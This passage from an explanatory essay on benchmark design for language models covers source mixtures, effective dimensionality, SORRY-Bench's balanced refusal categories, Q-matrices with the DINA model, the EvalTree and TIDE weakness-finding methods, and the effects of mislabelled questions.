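GPT-5-mini did equally well on both groups. It fell five places because the other models did much better without the Reddit posts. Only 3.2 points separate third place from eighth on the remaining cases, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the order of these six is mostly due to chance. The differences are much larger on the Reddit posts, where GPT-5-mini beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24 points.

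The source of a case matters partly because some sources tend to have more urgent cases than others. Half of the clear cases are emergencies, but this share rises to 63% without the Reddit posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the urgency in 25% of cases and underestimated it in 4%, while GPT-5-mini overestimated it in 5.5% and underestimated it in 16.5%. A test with more emergencies favours Gemini, the more cautious model, because a model can't overestimate the urgency of an emergency.

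Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that the rankings are broadly stable, and most of their checks support this. Leaving out any of the three smallest sources moved no model by more than one place, and Claude Opus 4.7 always came first. But no single mixture of questions can determine whether GPT-5-mini is better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, because that depends on how many users have an emergency and how much worse it is to miss one than to send a healthy person to hospital.

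### Six scores, about two measurements

Averaging several benchmarks also produces a mixture, even if each benchmark counts equally. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which ranks 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks. When they weighted the benchmarks randomly, the leading model changed 38% of the time. The model that led with equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH, a set of competition problems.

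Some of the six scores are nearly redundant. The correlation between BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, was 0.96 across all the models. Including both therefore gives nearly the same measurement double weight. To estimate how many distinct measurements a group of scores contains, Sha and Zhao calculate its effective dimensionality,

$$ED = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

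where $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation between models that lies along the $i$-th independent direction. If one direction accounts for everything, the result is 1. Two equally important directions give 2, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 1.2. The six benchmarks together score 1.7.

The number of categories in a benchmark is a poor guide to its effective dimensionality. A test of how well models call software functions has 20 categories but an effective dimensionality of 1.5, so a designer could balance 20 categories and still measure nearly the same thing in each. BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks with one label, scores 29, though that is an upper bound and only eight or nine of its directions stand out clearly from noise.

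MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects have an effective dimensionality of only 1.1, but this is compatible with BenchHub's finding that subjects matter, because the figure depends on which models are compared. In a group that includes very weak and very strong models, the strong ones do better in every subject, and this general difference accounts for most of the variation. Differences between subjects matter more among similar models.

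The leaderboard has a more extreme example. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, had a correlation of about +0.5. In a selected group of 188 models, it was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size. If two scores have a correlation of $\rho$, no combined score can have a correlation with both of them higher than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

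For $\rho = -0.64$, this is 0.42. Within that group, any average that measures one ability well must measure the other poorly.

### Equal numbers of harmful requests

An uneven mixture of questions can also hide dangerous weaknesses. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models refuse unsafe requests. The paper reports that, across ten earlier test sets, requests about self-harm were less than a third as common as requests about fraud. *SORRY-Bench* instead has ten requests in each of its 44 categories.

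Suppose an earlier set contained three requests about fraud for each one about self-harm, and a model refused every request about fraud but only half of those about self-harm. It would comply with 12.5% of requests overall. With equal numbers of both, it would comply with 25%, so a developer would be more likely to notice the problem. But if the set also had 40 other categories in which the model refused every harmful request, the overall compliance rate would be close to zero even with equal numbers, and only the separate score for self-harm would reveal the failure.

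Ten requests can reveal a frequent failure but can't rule out an occasional one. If a model refuses all ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its compliance rate on similar requests still runs from 0% to 28%. *SORRY-Bench* also rewrites its requests in 20 ways, for example in other languages or dialects. These versions show whether wording affects refusals, but they add no new harmful requests to a category, just as filling a GSM-Symbolic template 50 times adds no new type of problem.

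Equal numbers of questions in each category don't reflect how much harm each kind of compliance would do. A developer who considers some categories far more dangerous than others has to weight the categories separately or set a limit for each.

### A table of skills

Category scores show where a model fails, but one question can require several skills. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities with tests, record these requirements in a Q-matrix. This table has a row for each test item and a column for each skill, and a 1 means that the item requires the skill.

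Take counting and comparing in the box test, and assume that the model can read the questions. Here is a Q-matrix for three items. The first and third come with a list of what is in the box:

| Item | Counting | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| How many red balls are in the box? | 1 | 0 |
| A box holds 3 red balls and 2 blue cubes. Are there more red balls? | 0 | 1 |
| Are there more red balls than blue cubes in the box? | 1 | 1 |

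The second item gives the counts, so a model can answer it without counting anything.

The DINA model turns this table into predictions. (The name stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate", since a test taker needs the first required skill and the second and so on.) Each item $j$ has a slip rate $s_j$, the chance of a wrong answer from somebody who has all the required skills. It also has a guess rate $g_j$, the chance of a right answer from somebody who lacks at least one. The probability of a correct answer is

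$$P_j = \begin{cases} 1-s_j & \text{with every required skill} \\ g_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With two skills, there are four possible skill profiles. Suppose the slip rate is 10% for every item and the guess rate is 20% for the first item and 50% for the other two, which are yes/no questions. The expected accuracies are:

| The model can | Counting item | Comparing item | Item that needs both |
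|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Only count | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Only compare | 20% | 90% | 50% |
| Do both | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If a test contains only items that need both skills, three of the four profiles produce the same score. Ten thousand such items could establish that a model lacks at least one skill, but not which of the three profiles it has. The two single-skill items together distinguish all four profiles, because each profile produces a different pair of results.

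Even single-skill items need some repetition, because a model can get one wrong by a slip or right by a guess. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is as likely as not to be able to compare, and asks it ten comparing questions. The probability that it can compare would be 33% after seven right answers, 82% after eight and 98% after nine.

### When a test can identify every profile

Psychometricians call a Q-matrix complete if every skill profile leads to a different set of expected results. Chiu, Douglas and Li showed in 2009 that, under the DINA model, a Q-matrix is complete only if each skill has at least one item that requires that skill alone.

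To distinguish every combination of skills a model might have, a benchmark needs, for each skill, a question that requires only that skill. For example, a model that can count but has no other skill outperforms a model with no skills only on questions that require counting alone, so an evaluator can't tell the two apart without such questions. The same argument applies to every other skill. With a single-skill question for each one, the evaluator can check the skills one by one, so ten well-chosen templates are enough to distinguish all 1,024 possible combinations of ten skills.

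A complete test can still be useless if the slip and guess rates are unknown. Estimating them from the answers requires many test takers and more items. Gu and Xu proved in 2019 that each skill must then appear in at least three items. They also proved that, after a single-skill item for each skill is set aside, no two skills may appear in exactly the same remaining items. Psychometricians often have answers from thousands of pupils, but an evaluator may have only one model and must then assume some of the rates or use the same rates for many items.

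These conditions matter for a recent use of DINA on language models, in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026). They had a language model tag the skills that each training problem requires, then used DINA to estimate which skills another model had mastered. They compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after training on accumulated synthetic data, using the school maths problems of GSM8K. The model's estimated mastery rose for data problems and for money and finance, where it was already strong, and fell for algebra and for time and scheduling, where it was weak.

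Luo and colleagues conclude that such training makes strong skills stronger and weak ones weaker. This could be true, but GSM8K was not designed to measure skills separately. A timetable problem also requires arithmetic and often several steps. If no problem requires only scheduling, the scheduling estimate for a model that also lacks arithmetic depends on the starting assumptions, not on the model's answers.

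DINA also treats each skill as something a model either has or lacks. Claude Opus 4.7 counted the shapes correctly in every picture with up to ten, but made mistakes when there were more, so neither category fits its counting. A designer could split counting into two skills, one for small numbers and one for large, but each new skill would need its own questions.

### Skills that never appear alone

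Some skills can't be tested alone. Counting the red balls in a picture requires recognising red, and every written question also tests reading. Suppose skill B can only be tested together with skill A. The best possible test then has items that need only A and items that need both. It can identify models with A alone and models with both skills, but it can't distinguish a model that has only B from one that has neither.

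Whether this matters depends on the skills. If skill B requires skill A, the way long division requires subtraction, no model has only B and the test loses no information. But a model might be able to compare sizes but not see the objects clearly. A developer who saw it fail the questions on both skills might then train it on comparisons it could already make.

The problem disappears if the model turns out to have skill A. CLEVR's attention model could look up sizes, so its chance-level score on comparing them suggested that it couldn't do the comparison. If it had also failed to look up sizes, we would have learned nothing more from the comparison score.

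A designer can also do the first step for the model. Bahdanau and colleagues gave a network the correct programs so that it didn't have to translate the questions, and the comparing item in the box test gives the counts. But comparing two written numbers may be easier than comparing two counts that a model has to keep in memory, so a model could pass both single-skill items and still fail the item that needs both skills. That item is therefore still useful as a test of the combination.

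### Weakness profiles from finished tests

Most benchmarks don't come with a Q-matrix, so researchers have looked for ways to find weaknesses from the questions and a model's results. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, arrange a benchmark's questions in a tree of increasingly specific skills:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires.
2. Another program converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers.
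3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into groups, then divides each group again, until every question is on its own.
4. A language model writes a description of each group, starting from the smallest.

EvalTree then looks for groups where the evaluated model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups are also below the threshold. For example, if a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at basic arithmetic, the report should name abstract algebra rather than mathematics in general. On MATH, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

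Nobody knows all the real weaknesses of a model, so Zeng and colleagues invented a model whose weaknesses they did know. They wrote a list of ten weaknesses, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its solutions. GPT-4o mini decided which MATH questions required each one. The researchers then generated right and wrong answers at random, with a probability of

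$$P(\text{correct}) = p\,d^{\,m}$$

where $m$ is the number of planted weaknesses that a question involves. In one version, with $p=0.7$ and $d=0.2$, the imaginary model had a 70% chance on ordinary questions, 14% on questions with one planted weakness and under 3% on those with two.

They compared EvalTree with two other methods. TextDiff shows a language model 50 questions that the evaluated model got wrong and 50 that it got right, and asks for likely weaknesses. QualEval sorts all the questions into 20 skills without any smaller subdivisions. Here are the results when each method named ten weaknesses. Precision measures how much of what a method reported belonged to the planted weaknesses, recall measures how much of the planted weaknesses it found, and F1 combines the two:

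| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The other methods found nearly every weakness because their descriptions were broad. For example, TextDiff reported trouble with "the properties of polynomials and their roots", while EvalTree named Vieta's formulas. A developer who followed TextDiff's description would spend effort on many questions that the model could already answer.

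This test was easier than diagnosing a real model. Few real weaknesses lower accuracy from 70% to 14%, although EvalTree also did better than the other methods in milder versions, where accuracy fell to 28% or 35%. More importantly, the test used GPT-4o mini's labels both to place the weaknesses and to score how well each method found them. If GPT-4o mini wrongly labeled a question as requiring Vieta's formulas, the imaginary model still did badly on it. The test therefore shows that EvalTree can recover a pattern in the labels, but not that the labels describe the skills a real model needs.

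A further experiment depends less on the labels. Zeng and colleagues generated 128 training problems aimed at the weaknesses that EvalTree had found in Llama 3.1 8B. Training on these raised the model's accuracy on new MATH questions from 48.7% to 52.4%, a gain 2.5 times as large as that from the same number of general maths problems. The reported weaknesses were accurate enough to help in choosing training problems, whatever their exact causes.

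### Groups based on how models behave

EvalTree groups questions by the similarity of their descriptions, so it may put together questions that sound alike but are hard for models in different ways. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the results of several models to choose the groups. At each branch, a language model suggests ten ways to divide the questions, such as by topic or by number of steps, without seeing any model's answers, and then sorts the questions according to each suggestion.

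The program chooses the division of questions that scores best on two measures, adjusted to avoid very uneven groups. The first is how much more consistent each model's results become within the groups. For example, if a model gets half of the questions right, the variance of its results is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the questions are then divided into two equal groups, and the model gets 80% right in one and 20% in the other, the variance falls to 0.16 in each, a gain of 0.09. The second is how much further apart the models' average scores are within the new groups than before the division.

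Chen and colleagues built the trees from 1,500 questions per benchmark and checked whether the weak groups were still weak on another 1,500, without planting any weaknesses. On BBH, the order of the weak groups in the two halves correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 for the five models tested, and accuracy in the selected weak groups was 20 to 33 points below each model's average. EvalTree's correlations on the same benchmark ranged from −0.87 to 0.42.

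When the researchers chose randomly among the suggested divisions, the order of the groups was about as consistent, but the weak groups scored only 1.5 points below average, compared with 13.6 for the full method. Using the models' results therefore helped find groups with low scores. But a consistently low score could still mean that the questions are hard for everyone. Chen and colleagues argue that their measures avoid this, because a group that every model fails offers no reason to divide it further. However, the division that creates such a group scores very well. If every model fails the same half of the questions and passes the other half, separating the halves reduces the variance from 0.25 to zero, the largest gain possible.

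Comparing two models on the same group of questions avoids this problem, since both face equally hard questions. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were only a point apart overall, but Claude scored 81.0% on reasoning about anatomy and GPT-5.4 scored 61.9%. On contract law, GPT-5.4 led 88.9% to 77.8%.

These examples are less convincing than they look. The method requires at least 100 questions in a group when it builds the tree, but the percentages match much smaller counts, with 17 and 13 right answers out of 21 for anatomy and 8 and 7 out of 9 for contract law. If those are the real counts, the difference in law is a single question and the one in anatomy could easily be chance. The researchers also picked the largest gaps from many groups, and some large gaps will appear by chance. A fall of 41.2 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 on calculations with large numbers is harder to dismiss,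 even though it matches only 7 questions out of 17.

### What wrong labels do

DINA, EvalTree and TIDE all need each question to be labeled with what it requires, usually by a language model. Random mistakes in the labels make real differences look smaller. BenchHub's subject labels were 87.1% accurate on a set of checked questions. If 13% of the questions in each of two subjects belonged to the other, a true difference of 10 points between the subjects would appear as 7.4 points. Random mistakes alone would therefore not create the differences between subjects that BenchHub found. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that its results held up when up to 1.5% of the labels were wrong, which is far below the error rate of about 13% for subject labels.

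Systematic mistakes are worse, because they can lead the evaluator to blame the wrong skill. Suppose a labeller marks ten questions as requiring only counting, but five of them ask "How many more red balls than blue cubes are there?", which also requires subtraction. A model that can count but not subtract should get about 90% of the real counting questions right and 20% of the others, for a total of five or six out of ten. With the same slip and guess rates as before and a starting probability of 50% that the model can count, five right answers would lower that probability to 5%, while six would raise it to 67%. The evaluator might therefore conclude that the model can't count. The labelling error would also make the Q-matrix look complete when it might have no item that requires subtraction alone.

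Some weaknesses that a diagnosis finds are unrelated to the skills it lists. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low on "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication". An automatic filter classified 19.5% of the requests in that group as toxic, compared with 4.7% on the whole site. When only one of the two answers to a request in the group was toxic, people preferred it 87% of the time. GPT-4 had lost votes mostly for refusing, so training it on those votes to improve its communication would have made it less safe.

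Questions generated by a program have a clear advantage here, because the program records the steps that lead to the answer. CLEVR's functional programs are nearly a Q-matrix already, with a column for each function. But these records can list more skills than a question requires, because a model can sometimes skip a step and still get the right answer. Evaluators can correct for this by taking the skills from Johnson and colleagues' effective questions instead of the full programs.
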